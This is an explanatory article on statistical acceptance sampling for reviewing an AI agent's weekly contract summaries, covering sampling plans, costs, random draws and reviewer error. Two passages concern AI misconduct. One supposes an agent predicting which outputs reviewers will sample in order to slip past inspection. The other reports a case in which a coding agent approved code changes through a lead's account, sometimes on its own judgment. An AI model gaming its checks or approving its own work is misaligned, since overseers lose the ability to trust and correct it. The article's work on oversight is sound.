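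Most important for agents, the rule assumes a known and stable defect rate. Deming wanted producers to plot the rate over time on a *control chart*, which has limits showing how much variation chance alone would cause. SPC for Excel notes that even where his rule calls for no inspection, the buyer must still inspect enough to know that the process remains stable. In 1985, Papadakis pointed out that the rule also assumes that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. He examined several cases from manufacturing and found that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that better processes would eventually make this inspection unnecessary, but in several of the cases it was still needed after a long time.

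### When some lots are much worse than others

Suppose instead that the agent's defect rate is 1% in nine weeks out of ten and 10% in the tenth, perhaps because someone has changed a prompt or a client has sent unusual contracts. If the reviewers knew which kind of week it was, Mood's argument would still apply. Because they don't know, a high number of defective summaries in the sample is evidence of a bad week, and therefore of more defective summaries among the unread ones.

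The size of this effect depends on how much the defect rate varies. Within a lot with rate p, the sample and the remainder are independent, with np and (N − n)p expected defectives. The two counts are therefore related only through p, and if σ² is the variance of p between lots, their covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\text{sample},\text{remainder})=n(N-n)\sigma^2$$

The difference in defect rate between accepted and rejected lots is zero for a steady agent and grows as lots become more unequal. With the uneven agent and the plan (80, 2), the unread summaries are 1.0% defective on average in accepted lots and 7.3% in rejected lots. A steady agent with the same overall average of 1.9% would have 1.9% in both.

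The table gives the expected weekly cost of each policy, using the same costs of $10 and $400. Under sampling, the company accepts the lot if the sample contains at most two defectives and otherwise pays for someone to read the rest. Reviewers correct everything they find.

| Agent's defect rate | No review | Sampling with (80, 2) | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1% | $4,000 | $4,740 | $10,000 |
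| Steady at 1.9% | $7,600 | $8,220 | $10,000 |
| Steady at 4% | $16,000 | $12,070 | $10,000 |
| 1% in nine weeks of ten, 10% in the tenth | $7,600 | $5,290 | $10,000 |

For the three steady agents, Deming is right that sampling is never the cheapest policy. The uneven agent has the same 1.9% average as the agent in the second row, but sampling its work saves about $2,300 a week compared with no review. A company that applied the all-or-none rule to that average would choose no review, because 1.9% is below the 2.5% threshold. At these prices, sampling costs less than no review if a 10% week occurs more than about once in 41 weeks.

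In *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, Hald (1978) treats protection against outlier lots as the main purpose of sampling. He considers a manufacturer that knows from past records what its normal lots look like. Sooner or later something goes wrong, and the lots made before anyone notices are outliers. If normal lots have few enough defects and outliers never occur, the manufacturer should accept every lot without inspection. Otherwise, it samples every lot and rejects a few normal ones in exchange for protection, much as one pays for insurance.

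In Hald's experience, even normal lots usually differed from one another, and a model in which the defect rate drifts at random fitted most records well. If some normal lots are bad enough to reject, sampling helps to find them as well as the outliers.

Wheeler (2014) objects in *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 2* that users of sampling plans have to believe both that each lot is uniform and that successive lots are completely different. William Levinson, a reader, replied that the switching rules already allow for changes in the process. The two beliefs can also both be true of an agent whose prompt changes only on Mondays.

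### When the company does not know the defect rate

A company can't compare a new agent's defect rate with the break-even rate until somebody has read some of the agent's work. As Puntel observes, Deming's rule therefore requires inspection before anyone can decide whether to inspect, and again whenever the defect rate may have changed. Barlow and Zhang published a critique of Deming's discussion in the 1980s and followed it with a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a range of possible defect rates and revises it as results come in.

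When the agent's defect rate is unknown, the sample results are evidence about the rest of the lot, even if the agent is perfectly steady. Mood's conclusion holds only if the rate is already known, since otherwise each defective the reviewers find is a reason to expect more. Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, worked out what an inspector should do when the rate is unknown. The inspector checks one unit at a time and, after each, compares the number of defectives so far with a limit for that many inspections. If the count is at or below the limit, the inspector stops and sends out the lot. If not, the inspector checks another unit.

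A simpler calculation treats every defect rate as equally likely at the start. After d defectives in n summaries, the expected rate among the unread summaries is then (d + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Baudin applies to whole lots. For a sample of 80, the expected rate is 1.2% after no defectives, 2.4% after one, 3.7% after two and 7.3% after five. With a break-even rate of 2.5%, the company should accept the unread summaries after finding no defectives or one, and keep reading after two or more. However, the starting assumption implies an expected defect rate of 50% before any reading, which is too pessimistic for any agent a company would seriously consider. If trials have suggested a rate nearer 1%, the company would need to find more than two defectives to justify reading on.

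A company learns less from sampling a stable producer's work as its record of that producer grows. Baudin gives the example of a supplier that has delivered a million parts, three of them defective. Without inspection, the next lot of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts and finding them all good raises the chance to only 99.7%. But these figures assume the supplier still works as it did before. A company that replaces the model behind its agent may not be able to rely much on the old record.

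The weekly samples also help the company learn about the agent itself, apart from whether to accept each lot. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes studies that estimate how many units in an existing set belong to some class from studies that guide action on the process to improve what it makes in future. If an agent is steady, reading 80 summaries is little help in judging the other 920 from the same week. But after ten weeks the company has read 800 summaries and has a fair estimate of the agent's defect rate, which it needs to apply Deming's rule.

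### How steady agents are

An agent that keeps the same model, prompt and tools and reads one type of contract may have a nearly constant defect rate. Deciding lot by lot would add little for such an agent. But a bad model update or prompt edit can spoil an entire lot, and an unfamiliar type of contract can spoil part of one, producing the kind of outliers Hald had in mind.

The published evidence on agents is indirect. The tests on engineering requirements and Russo's correlations for public code give some reason to expect differences between model versions and between repositories. But a company would need a week-by-week record of defects from one workflow to choose between Deming's rule and a sampling plan.

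The company can build that record from its own samples. Suppose reviewers read 80 summaries a week for ten weeks and find 16 defectives, an average of 2%. If the agent's defect rate is steady, the weekly counts should have a variance of about 80 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 1.6. Counts of 1, 2, 0, 3, 1, 2, 2, 1, 3 and 1 have a variance of 0.9, which is consistent with chance alone. Counts of 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 9, 1, 0, 1 and 1 have the same average but a variance of 7.2, more than four times what is expected from chance. In the second case, the defect rate varies between weeks with a standard deviation of roughly three percentage points. Reviewers should look into the week with nine defectives, and the company has good reason to keep sampling.

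A record with no bad weeks is weaker evidence, because even if one week in ten is bad, there is about a 35% chance that ten weeks will include no bad ones. The company should therefore also consider what could change, such as the model version, the prompt and the mix of clients. If somebody edits the agent's prompt every few days, a steady record is not strong evidence of how the agent will perform next week.

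### Choosing among the three

The company should draw a sample from a lot when the result could change what it does with the unread summaries. To check this, it calculates the break-even rate k₁/k₂, adjusted for the reviewers' sensitivity, and compares it with the range of plausible defect rates for the next lot.

If the whole range is above the break-even rate, the company should read everything, or stop using the agent for this work until it improves. Reading a sample first would only delay the decision. If the whole range is below the break-even rate and the conditions of production are under control, the company can accept each lot without waiting for a sample. It should still read some summaries regularly, because it has no other way of knowing whether the range is still right. If the range includes the break-even rate, because the error rate is unknown or because lots differ, the company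 should sample and use the result to decide, provided the likely saving exceeds the cost of reading the sample. It may not for small lots. A sample of 80 from a lot of 100 summaries is nearly a full review, and Hald notes that accepting small lots uninspected can be the cheapest policy even when their quality varies.

An agent nearly always belongs in the sampling group when it is new or when its model, prompt or tools have just changed. It can leave the group once it has a long enough record and nothing important has changed.

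The right choice can differ between classes of defect. Suppose a wrong cancellation date costs $20,000 on average and a reviewer can check that one field against the contract for $2. The check pays for itself if more than 0.01% of the dates are wrong, or one in 10,000 summaries, and few companies could show that their agent does better than that. The company should check the cancellation date in all 1,000 summaries, if it can find the staff, and sample the other fields. Cheap automated checks are worth running on every summary for the same reason. A program that costs $0.10 a summary and catches half the defects pays for itself at any defect rate above 0.05%. If it cut a steady defect rate of 4% to 2%, full human review would no longer pay for itself, because that requires a rate of at least 2.5%. The defects that the program missed might also be harder for people to find.

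## Choosing the sample size and the acceptance number

A company that samples its agent's summaries can take a sampling plan from the military tables, such as the plan (80, 2) for a lot of 1,000 and an AQL of 1%, or work out its own from the risks it is willing to take. Either way, it should look at the chance of acceptance over a range of defect rates, because two plans with the same AQL can let through very different numbers of bad lots.

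### The exact chance of acceptance

For one particular lot, the binomial formula is only an approximation, because reviewers never read the same summary twice and each one they take leaves fewer to draw from. For a lot of N units with D defectives, the exact chance of acceptance comes from the *hypergeometric distribution*:

$$P_a=\sum_{k=0}^{c}\frac{\binom{D}{k}\binom{N-D}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

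The denominator is the number of different samples of n units that reviewers could draw. The numerator is the number of those samples with exactly k defectives, which is the number of ways to pick k of the D defective units times the number of ways to pick the rest from the good ones. For the plan (80, 2) and a lot of 1,000, the two formulas give:

| True defect rate | Defectives in the lot | Exact chance of acceptance | Binomial approximation |
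|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 96.1% | 95.3% |
| 2% | 20 | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| 6.5% | 65 | 9.2% | 10.1% |

The approximation works here because the reviewers read only 8% of the lot. Klie and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb that the sample should be less than a tenth of the lot. Above that, the error can be large. Suppose the company applies (80, 2) to a lot of 100 summaries, two of which are defective. Reviewers can't find more than two defectives, so the lot is certain to pass, but the binomial formula gives a 78.4% chance. With five defectives, the exact chance of passing is 5.3%, but the formula gives 23.1%. Klie and colleagues wanted samples of several hundred, for which the approximation was safe only with lots of more than about 5,000.

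If the company wants to know how often lots from an agent with a constant 2% error rate will pass over many weeks, the binomial formula is exact for any lot size, because the number of defectives varies from lot to lot. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* therefore recommends the hypergeometric curve for an isolated lot and the binomial curve for a continuing series.

### Reading a plan from the tables

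NIST divides the use of MIL-STD-105E into seven steps. For the weekly summaries, they are:

1. Decide on the AQL. The company chooses 1%.
2. Decide on the inspection level, which sets how the sample size grows with the lot size. Most users choose general level II.
3. Determine the lot size, which is 1,000.
4. Look up the code letter. Lots of 501 to 1,200 units at level II have the letter J, as in China2West's *Sampling Size Code Letters* (2015), a supplier's copy of the table.
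5. Choose between single, double and multiple sampling. The company chooses single.
6. Look up the plan for letter J and an AQL of 1%. The sample size is 80, which QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) also gives for this lot size, and the acceptance number is 2.
7. Start with normal inspection, and make it stricter or lighter as the results of later lots require.

The acceptance number depends on how many defectives the sample would contain on average at the AQL. It is two when that average is about 0.8, as it is for 80 units at an AQL of 1%. *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, a guide to inspecting food in international trade from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), also allows two defectives in a sample of 50 at an AQL of 1.5% and in a sample of 13 at 6.5%.

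The inspection level can change the sample size considerably. The Department of Defense offers level I for users who need less discrimination between good and bad lots, and level III for those who need more. For 1,000 summaries, level I gives the code letter G, which has a nominal sample size of 32. The tables have no plan for G at an AQL of 1%, so an arrow directs the user to a sample of 50 with an acceptance number of 1. Level III gives a sample of 125 with an acceptance number of 3.

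| Level | Plan | Chance of acceptance at 1% defective | At 5% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (50, 1) | 91% | 28% |
| II | (80, 2) | 95% | 23% |
| III | (125, 3) | 96% | 12% |

All three plans are for "AQL 1%". Work from an agent with a 1% defect rate has a similar chance of passing under each, but a lot that is 5% defective is more than twice as likely to pass at level I as at level III. The agricultural title of the US Code of Federal Regulations (*7 CFR Part 43*) says that lots at the AQL pass about 95% of the time. That is about right for level II here, but the pass rate is lower with smaller samples.

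At any level, as the curve for (80, 2) showed, "AQL 1%" does not mean that accepted lots have at most 1% defectives. The sample result also leaves a lot's defect rate uncertain. If reviewers find two defectives in 80 and accept the lot, a 95% confidence interval for its defect rate runs from 0.3% to 8.7%.

The tables call for larger samples from larger lots, but the sample grows more slowly than the lot. At level II, a lot of 10,000 needs 200 reviews, two and a half times as many as a lot of 1,000. FAO notes that the share of the lot inspected hardly matters in designing a plan unless the lot is quite small. A sample of 80 gives nearly the same protection for 10,000 summaries as for 1,000. The larger sample is still worth the extra reviews because a wrong decision about 10,000 summaries does more damage.

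The company can get more from its reviewers by combining two weeks into a lot of 2,000 and basing one decision on 160 reviews. The plan (160, 4) accepts 98% of lots with 1% defectives and only 9% of lots with 5%, which is better on both counts than (80, 2). But the company waits up to two weeks for a decision, and each rejection puts twice as many summaries in doubt. The two weeks must also be alike, with no change of model or prompt between them.

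### Fixing two points on the curve

Starting from an AQL sets only the upper end of the curve and leaves the protection at the lower end unspecified. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* instead specifies two points and solves for the plan whose curve passes through them. The company might want lots with 1% defectives to pass at least 95% of the time, and lots with 5% to pass at most 10%.

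There is no formula for n and c, so one searches. Klie and colleagues describe the procedure. For each acceptance number, starting from zero, find the largest sample that still accepts enough good lots and the smallest sample that rejects enough bad ones. Stop at the first acceptance number where the second figure is no larger than the first. The binomial formula gives:

| Acceptance number c | Largest n that passes 1% lots at least 95% of the time | Smallest n that passes 5% lots at most 10% of the time |
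|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 35 | 77 |
| 2 | 82 | 105 |
| 3 | 137 | 132 |

With c = 2, no sample size works, because the sample would have to be at most 82 and at least 105. With c = 3, any sample from 132 to 137 works, so the plan with the smallest sample is (132, 3). The exact formula for a lot of 1,000 reduces that sample to 128.

Both figures are well above the 80 summaries the reviewers can read. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, discusses this situation for US military testing, where the budget often fixes the number of trials. In one example, the tester can run 50 trials and wants to pass systems that fail 10% of the time but not those that fail 20% of the time. Allowing six failures leaves a 23% chance of rejecting the good system and a 10% chance of accepting the bad one. With seven failures allowed, the chances are 12%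 and 19%. In Truett's view, no calculation gives the right answer, and whoever is responsible must decide which party should bear the larger risk.

With 80 reviews, the company has these choices:

| Plan | Chance of rejecting a lot with 1% defectives | Chance of accepting a lot with 5% defectives |
|---|---|---|
| (80, 0) | 55% | 2% |
| (80, 1) | 19% | 9% |
| (80, 2) | 5% | 23% |
| (80, 3) | 1% | 43% |

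The plan from the military tables strongly favours the producer. That made sense when the buyer could count on tighter inspection for a supplier whose lots kept failing. A company that relies on each week's summaries as they arrive, and can easily recheck a rejected lot, might prefer the (80, 1) plan, which rejects almost one good lot in five.

It could also ask for less. The sample size depends largely on the ratio between the two defect rates. In an FAO example, a customer could use any lot of milk powder if no more than 20% of it was discoloured. If lots with 5% discoloured powder should usually pass, inspectors need 38 samples. If lots with 10% should pass, they need 109, and with 15% they need 500. The manufacturer chose 10%. The company with the summaries could likewise decide that it only needs to catch lots with 6.5% defective summaries, which (80, 2) already does about 90% of the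 time.

### Plans that read fewer summaries

The search table shows a cheaper way to catch lots with 5% defectives. If the company accepts a lot only when the sample has no defectives at all, 45 reviews are enough. For such a plan the sum has a single term, and with β for the acceptable chance of passing a lot with defect rate p, the sample size is

$$n=\frac{\log \beta}{\log(1-p)}$$

FAO says that inspectors use zero-acceptance plans for critical matters such as pathogens and foreign bodies in food. It suspects that some people also choose them because a limit above zero looks like permission to deliver defective goods. Quality Digest's *Using MIL-STD-105 As A Process Control Procedure* acknowledges their emotional appeal but warns that they protect the consumer no better than plans with a higher limit at the defect rate they were designed for. A sample of 45 with a limit of zero and a sample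 of 132 with a limit of three both accept about one in ten lots that are 5% defective.

The plans (45, 0) and (134, 3) differ in how often they reject good lots. A lot of 1,000 with ten defectives passes (45, 0) only 63% of the time. If the company reads the rest of every rejected lot, it will read about 400 summaries in an average week under (45, 0) and about 160 under (134, 3). The smaller sample reduces the reading only if the agent is very good. With one defective per 1,000, the weekly averages are about 90 and 134. Where the military tables give an acceptance number of zero, the Department of Defense lets users choose the plan with an acceptance number of one and a larger sample instead.

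*Double sampling* keeps the larger plan's protection and reduces the reading. Reviewers take a first sample and stop if the result is clearly good or clearly bad. If it is in between, they take a second sample and decide on the total. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares the plan (134, 3) with a double plan for the same lot of 1,000. Reviewers read 88 units, accept the lot if they find at most one defective and reject it if they find four or more. After two or three, they read another 88 and accept if the total is at most four. The average number of reviews is

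$$\text{ASN}=n_1+n_2\,P(\text{the first sample is inconclusive})$$

where ASN stands for average sample number. At a defect rate of 1%, the first sample is inconclusive about 21% of the time, so the average is 88 + 0.21 × 88, or about 106.

An average of 106 reviews is still more than the 80 the team can do, and in some weeks this plan requires 176. A smaller double plan might suit the company better. The Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) has one for lots of 401 to 10,000, with a first sample of 34. Inspectors accept the lot if they find no defectives and reject it if they find four or more. If they find one to three, they read 34 more and accept the lot if the total is at most three. A lot with 1% defectives takes about 44 reviews on average, and no lot takes more than 68. But the plan was designed to have a 90% chance of rejecting lots with 10% defectives, and it is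 less likely to reject lots with fewer. It accepts a lot with 5% defectives 57% of the time.

*Sequential sampling* takes the idea further by having reviewers decide after every summary whether to accept the lot, reject it or check another summary. The standard method, Abraham Wald's test from the 1940s, uses a running score of how many times as likely the results are at a high defect rate as at a low one. The score starts at 1. For rates of 5% and 1%, each defective summary multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each good one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the company wants a 5% risk of rejecting a lot with 1% defective and a 10% risk of accepting one with 5% defective, reviewers accept when the score falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, and reject when it reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18.

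Reviewers accept the lot if the first 55 summaries are all good. If they have found one defective, they need to read 95 before accepting. They reject on a second defective within the first 9 summaries, a third within the first 49 or a fourth within the first 90. By Wald's approximations, they read an average of about 81 summaries when the defect rate is 1% and about 58 when it is 5%. The average peaks at about 98 when the rate is 2.5%, because the results then tend to favor neither 1% nor 5%.

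The next table compares the four approaches. The figures for the first three are exact for a lot of 1,000.

| Plan | Accepts at 1% | Accepts at 5% | Average reviews at 1% | Average reviews at 5% | Most reviews for one lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero acceptance, (45, 0) | 63% | 9% | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Single, (134, 3) | 97% | 8% | 134 | 134 | 134 |
| Double, 88 + 88 | 98% | 8% | 106 | 113 | 176 |
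| Sequential | about 95% | about 10% | about 81 | about 58 | No limit unless the company sets one |

Klie and colleagues suggest stopping a sequential test when it reaches the sample size of the matching single-sampling plan, and then using that plan's acceptance number.

These savings make inspection harder to administer. Reviewers working at the same time must pool their results as they go, and a manager can't know in advance how many hours the week's inspection will take. *Multiple sampling*, which uses up to seven small samples, falls between double and sequential sampling. *AQL Based Acceptance Sampling Schemes*, a guide to software for the standard tables, compares a single sample of 200 with a double plan of up to two samples of 125 and a multiple plan of up to seven samples of 50. The three plans have nearly the same curves, so a company can start with the single plan and change later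 without altering its protection much.

### A trial on annotated data

The closest published test of these plans on work like an agent's concerns annotated data, meaning texts that people have labelled so that a machine learning system can learn from them. Klie and colleagues wanted to know how many labels an expert must check before accepting a batch. They compared acceptance sampling with the more common approach of estimating the error rate, and they used two settings:

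| | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate that should pass | 1% | 2% |
| Error rate that should fail | 3% | 5% |
| Risk of rejecting a good batch | 1% | 5% |
| Risk of accepting a bad batch | 10% | 20% |
| Margin of error for the estimate | ±1 point | ±2 points |

They tried the plans on two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had found. CoNLL 2003, a collection of news sentences with the names marked, had errors in 217 of 3,380 sentences, or 6.4%. IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, had 499 errors in 24,799 reviews, or 2.0%. For each combination of plan, setting and dataset, they drew samples 1,000 times and counted the acceptances.

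The plans almost always rejected CoNLL, which was correct because its error rate is above the failing rate in both settings. Under the relaxed setting, the plans accepted IMDB for most samples. Under the strict setting, the results for IMDB were mixed because its 2% error rate falls between the rate that should pass and the rate that should fail. A plan doesn't guarantee either outcome for lots in this gap, which the literature calls the *indifference zone*.

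The figures below are the average number of items an expert would have read. "Stopping early" means that inspectors abandon the second sample once the errors exceed the limit. For the confidence interval, the lower figure applies when the true error rate equals the rate that should pass, and the higher figure applies when it equals the rate that should fail.

| Dataset and setting | Single | Double, stopping early | Sequential, with a cap | Confidence interval |
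|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL, strict | 585 | 361 | 92 | 803 to 1,389 |
| CoNLL, relaxed | 278 | 185 | 98 | 288 to 443 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 683 | 462 | 992 to 1,993 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 348 | 155 | 260 to 501 |

Sequential sampling needed the fewest items in every row, and it did best on CoNLL, where errors were frequent enough to allow an early decision. Klie and colleagues conclude that acceptance sampling can cut the required sample by up to half with the same statistical guarantees. A reduction is believable because deciding whether an error rate is nearer 1% or 3% takes less evidence than measuring it to within a percentage point.

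The size of the saving is less certain. It depends on the margin of error chosen for the estimate, and no statistical rule makes ±1 point the right match for a plan that separates 1% from 3%. In the last row, the smaller confidence interval needs fewer items than the single plan. The single plans also seem to be larger than the stated risks require. For a batch of 1,000, the strict plan requires reviewing 428 items and allows eight errors. By the exact formula, a batch with 3% errors would pass only about 5% of the time, half the allowed 10%. If the plans were calculated for half the stated risk, plans for the full risk would be smaller, and acceptance sampling would have done somewhat better.

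Klie and colleagues list several limits of their work. The calculations are theoretical, and nobody had yet used the plans in a live annotation project. Sequential sampling saves the most inspection when batches are clearly good or clearly bad, and it can lose its advantage when many fall in the indifference zone. The formulas also require independent errors, an assumption the researchers think should be checked because errors may depend on the text or the annotator. Money spent on inspection could also have paid for more annotations. The simulations assumed that the expert recognises every error.

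### How many accepted lots are bad

A plan that rarely accepts bad lots can still leave the company with many bad lots among those it accepts. The consumer's risk is the probability that a bad lot passes, but people who use the summaries want to know the probability that a lot that passed is bad. That probability depends on what share of the agent's lots are bad before inspection, and no sampling plan contains that information.

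Suppose every lot is either 1% or 5% defective, and the company uses (80, 2), which accepts 95.3% of the better lots and 23.1% of the worse ones. If 30 of every 100 lots are bad, about 7 of those 30 pass, along with about 67 of the 70 good ones. Of the 74 accepted lots, about 9% are bad. If 90 of every 100 are bad, about 21 bad lots and 10 good ones pass, so about 69% of the accepted lots are bad. In general, if a share π of the submitted lots are bad, Bayes' theorem gives

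$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{\pi\,P_a(5\%)}{\pi\,P_a(5\%)+(1-\pi)\,P_a(1\%)}$$

Even under a stricter plan, many accepted lots are bad if most submitted lots are bad. The plan (132, 3) accepts only 10% of bad lots, but if 90% of submitted lots are bad, 48% of the lots it accepts are bad.

The two chances are easy to confuse, even for specialists. Klie and colleagues correctly define the consumer's risk as the probability of accepting a bad batch, but a few lines later they treat it as the chance that an accepted batch has a low error rate. Statements of confidence can be misread in the same way. FAO says that an inspector who finds 60 randomly chosen items all good can claim "with 95% confidence" that at most 5% of the lot is defective. This means that a lot with more than 5% defectives would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. If nearly all of an agent's lots are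 that bad, most of the clean samples will still come from bad lots.

FAO notes that the classical risks are calculated from a known defect rate, and that saying anything about accepted lots also requires a *prior distribution*, a set of probabilities for the possible rates before inspection. Past inspections can supply one. A company with a few months of sample results can estimate how often its agent has a bad week and put that figure in the formula. With a new agent, it has no such record and should be slow to call accepted lots good, especially if it has been rejecting many others. Under (80, 2), lots with 1% defectives fail only about one week in twenty, so frequent rejections suggest that most lots are worse than that, including some that passed.

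### Single rare defects

Sampling helps least with defects that are very rare and very harmful. Say one summary in the lot of 1,000 gives a wrong cancellation date that will cost the company five years' fees. Reviewers who read 80 of the summaries have an 8% chance of reading that one. Lowering the acceptance number to zero doesn't change this, because reviewers can't reject a lot over a summary they haven't read. To have a 95% chance of finding it, they would need to read 950.

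The chance that a sample of 80 contains at least one bad summary rises slowly with the number of bad summaries in the lot. The chance is 34% with five in the lot and 57% with ten, and it reaches 95% only with 36.

Reviewers who keep sampling will eventually find that the agent makes this kind of mistake, but they will catch few of the individual cases. If one summary a week contains the mistake, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one in twelve weeks, and on average 11 of the 12 will go through unread in that time. A late discovery doesn't help with a contract that has already renewed, but if the fault is in the agent's prompt, the company can still correct the prompt and search the old summaries for the same error.

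The military tables have the same limit. The Department of Defense says its plans suit AQLs of 0.01% or higher, not processes with only a few defects per million. Even at an AQL of 0.1%, or one defective in 1,000, the smallest sample in the tables is 125 items, more than the company's reviewers can read in a week. That plan accepts a lot only if the sample contains no defectives, but it would still pass 87.5% of 1,000-item lots that contain exactly one.

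## Drawing the sample and judging each item

The risks calculated for a plan hold only if every summary has the same chance of selection and reviewers judge the selected ones correctly. A few precautions are enough to make the draw random. Judging correctly is harder, because people and AI reviewers both miss many faults, and the number of defective summaries they report doesn't show how many they missed.

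### Closing the lot and making the draw

The company should make the draw in this order:

1. Close the lot at a fixed time, such as five o'clock on Friday. After that, neither the agent nor the people who run it can add, remove or edit a summary.
2. Number the summaries from 1 to 1,000 and save the list with a *hash* of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anybody edits the file.
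3. Choose a starting number for a random number generator by a method nobody can predict or influence, such as rolling dice in front of a colleague.
4. Have the generator pick 80 different numbers between 1 and 1,000, and keep the starting number so that anyone can repeat the draw.

A random number generator given the same starting number always picks the same 80 summaries. An agent that could read the script and its starting number beforehand could predict which summaries the reviewers would open. Letting an operator redraw after seeing a bad sample is just as damaging. Under the plan (80, 2), which accepts a lot if a sample of 80 has at most 2 defective items, a lot with 4% defectives passes 37.5% of the time on one draw, but about 76% of the time if the operator can draw three times and keep the best sample.

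Reviewers also have to read the summaries they drew, even when one covers a 200-page contract. Suppose 100 of the week's contracts are very long and account for 20 of the 40 defective summaries. If reviewers replace every long contract they draw with a shorter one, they sample only the other 900 summaries, of which 2.2% are defective, and the lot's chance of acceptance rises to 74%. A summary that won't open should count as defective, since the people who need it can't open it either.

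For each verdict, the company should record the file's hash and who made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London fintech startup that required someone other than the author to approve each code change. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes merged into the main branch, excluding automatic updates, had such an approval. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on the lead's decision and sometimes it had decided alone, and no record showed which. A company whose sampling records had the same gap couldn't tell whether a person or an agent had judged a summary, and the two may miss very different shares of defects.

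### Drawing from sub-groups

In proportional sampling, reviewers draw at random from each group in proportion to its size, as with the 72 English and 8 German summaries in the earlier example. They add up the defective items from all groups and compare the total with the acceptance number as usual. With 1% of the English summaries and 31% of the German ones defective, the chance of acceptance falls only from 37.5% to about 34.5%.

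If the reviewers read 40 summaries from each language instead, they would expect to find 12.8 defectives, or 16% of the sample, even though only 4% of the lot is defective. They could still estimate the lot's rate by weighting each language's defect rate by its share of the lot, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 31% = 4%. But they couldn't compare the raw count with an acceptance number of two.

### Reviewing what looks risky

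Reviewers often know where mistakes are likely, but a random draw doesn't use that knowledge. If a fifth of the summaries of very long contracts are defective, a reviewer who reads 20 of them will find four defective ones on average, compared with 0.8 in 20 summaries drawn at random from the whole lot. Klie and colleagues note that several annotation projects have reduced the effort of correcting a dataset by using programs that pick out likely errors. They still recommend random sampling for estimating quality, because a sample of likely errors can give a biased error rate.

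Suppose the reviewers read 60 summaries chosen at random and another 20 of long contracts, then combined the results. In the lot with 4% defectives, they would expect 6.4 defectives in 80, or 8%, twice the true rate. Good lots would also fail more often. If a lot has 1% defectives and half of those are summaries of long contracts, the combined count exceeds two about 21% of the time, compared with 5% for a fully random sample.

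The company can do both kinds of review if it keeps the results separate. It draws the random sample first, from the whole lot, and only those summaries count towards acceptance. Reviewers then choose risky summaries from the rest. Any risky summary already in the random sample stays there. Somebody should shuffle the two piles together before the review, so that reviewers give both the same care. Reviewers correct every defect they find, but record those from the risky pile in a separate column.

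This leaves fewer random reviews. With 60 instead of 80, the company could use the plan (60, 1), which accepts 88% of lots with 1% defectives and 19% of lots with 5%. The plan (80, 2) accepts 95% and 23%. The company would reject more good lots but find about three more defectives in a typical week with 4% defectives, which may be worthwhile if the long contracts are also the valuable ones.

### How reviewers' mistakes change the count

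Reviewers can pass a defective summary or fail a good one. Let p be the true defect rate, s the reviewers' sensitivity and f their *false-alarm rate*, the share of good summaries they wrongly call defective. The rate they appear to find is

$$p_{\text{apparent}}=ps+(1-p)f$$

The term ps is the share of summaries that are defective and that reviewers recognise as defective, and (1 − p)f is the share that are good but that reviewers fail by mistake. With a defect rate p of 4%, a sensitivity s of 60% and a false-alarm rate f of 1%, the apparent rate is 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.01, or about 3.4%.

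That is close to the truth only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If these reviewers read all 1,000 summaries, they would find 24 of the 40 defective ones, miss 16, and fail about 10 good ones. More than a quarter of the summaries they rejected would be fine. A manager who saw only the total of 34 would have no reason to suspect either kind of mistake.

The same mistakes flatten the operating characteristic curve of (80, 2):

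| True defect rate | Apparent rate | Acceptance with perfect reviewers | Acceptance with s = 60%, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 95% | 86% |
| 4% | 3.4% | 37.5% | 49% |
| 6.5% | 4.8% | 10% | 25% |

When the defect rate is below about 2.4%, false alarms outnumber misses, so the lot looks worse than it is. Above that rate, the lot looks better than it is. The company therefore rejects more good lots and accepts more bad ones.

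A common remedy for false alarms is to have a senior colleague recheck every summary that a reviewer fails. This is fair to the agent, but by itself it makes the plan more lenient. Rechecking removes the false alarms but not the misses, so the apparent defect rate for a 4% lot drops to 2.4%, and its chance of acceptance rises from 49% to 70%. Reviewers with 60% sensitivity would need to read about 133 summaries (80/0.6) to roughly recover the original curve.

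If the company knows s and f, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$p=\frac{p_{\text{apparent}}-f}{s-f}$$

An apparent rate of 3.36% gives a corrected rate of 0.0236/0.59, or 4%. The correction works better on results from many weeks than on a single sample of 80, where one more or one fewer defective item changes the corrected rate by about two percentage points.

### How well people find faults

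Nobody appears to have measured reviewers' sensitivity on contract summaries. The closest figures come from *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment in which people checked a language model's responses, some with planted violations. Participants whose model asked no clarifying questions requested changes and named the planted violation in 38% of the faulty responses, compared with 30% for those whose model did ask, a gap small enough to be chance.

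Participants had noticed more faults than they reported. They said they had noticed the specific problem in 50% and 40% of the faulty responses, or 73% and 63% counting vague suspicions that something was wrong. But people who only suspected a fault still accepted the text about 90% of the time. The company could give its reviewers a "not sure" box for such suspicions, which would send the summary to a second reader.

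A sensitivity of 38% would badly weaken the plan. With no false alarms, a lot with 4% defective items would appear to have about 1.5%, and would pass 88% of the time. Trained reviewers with written criteria and the contract beside them should do better, though the experiment can't show how much better.

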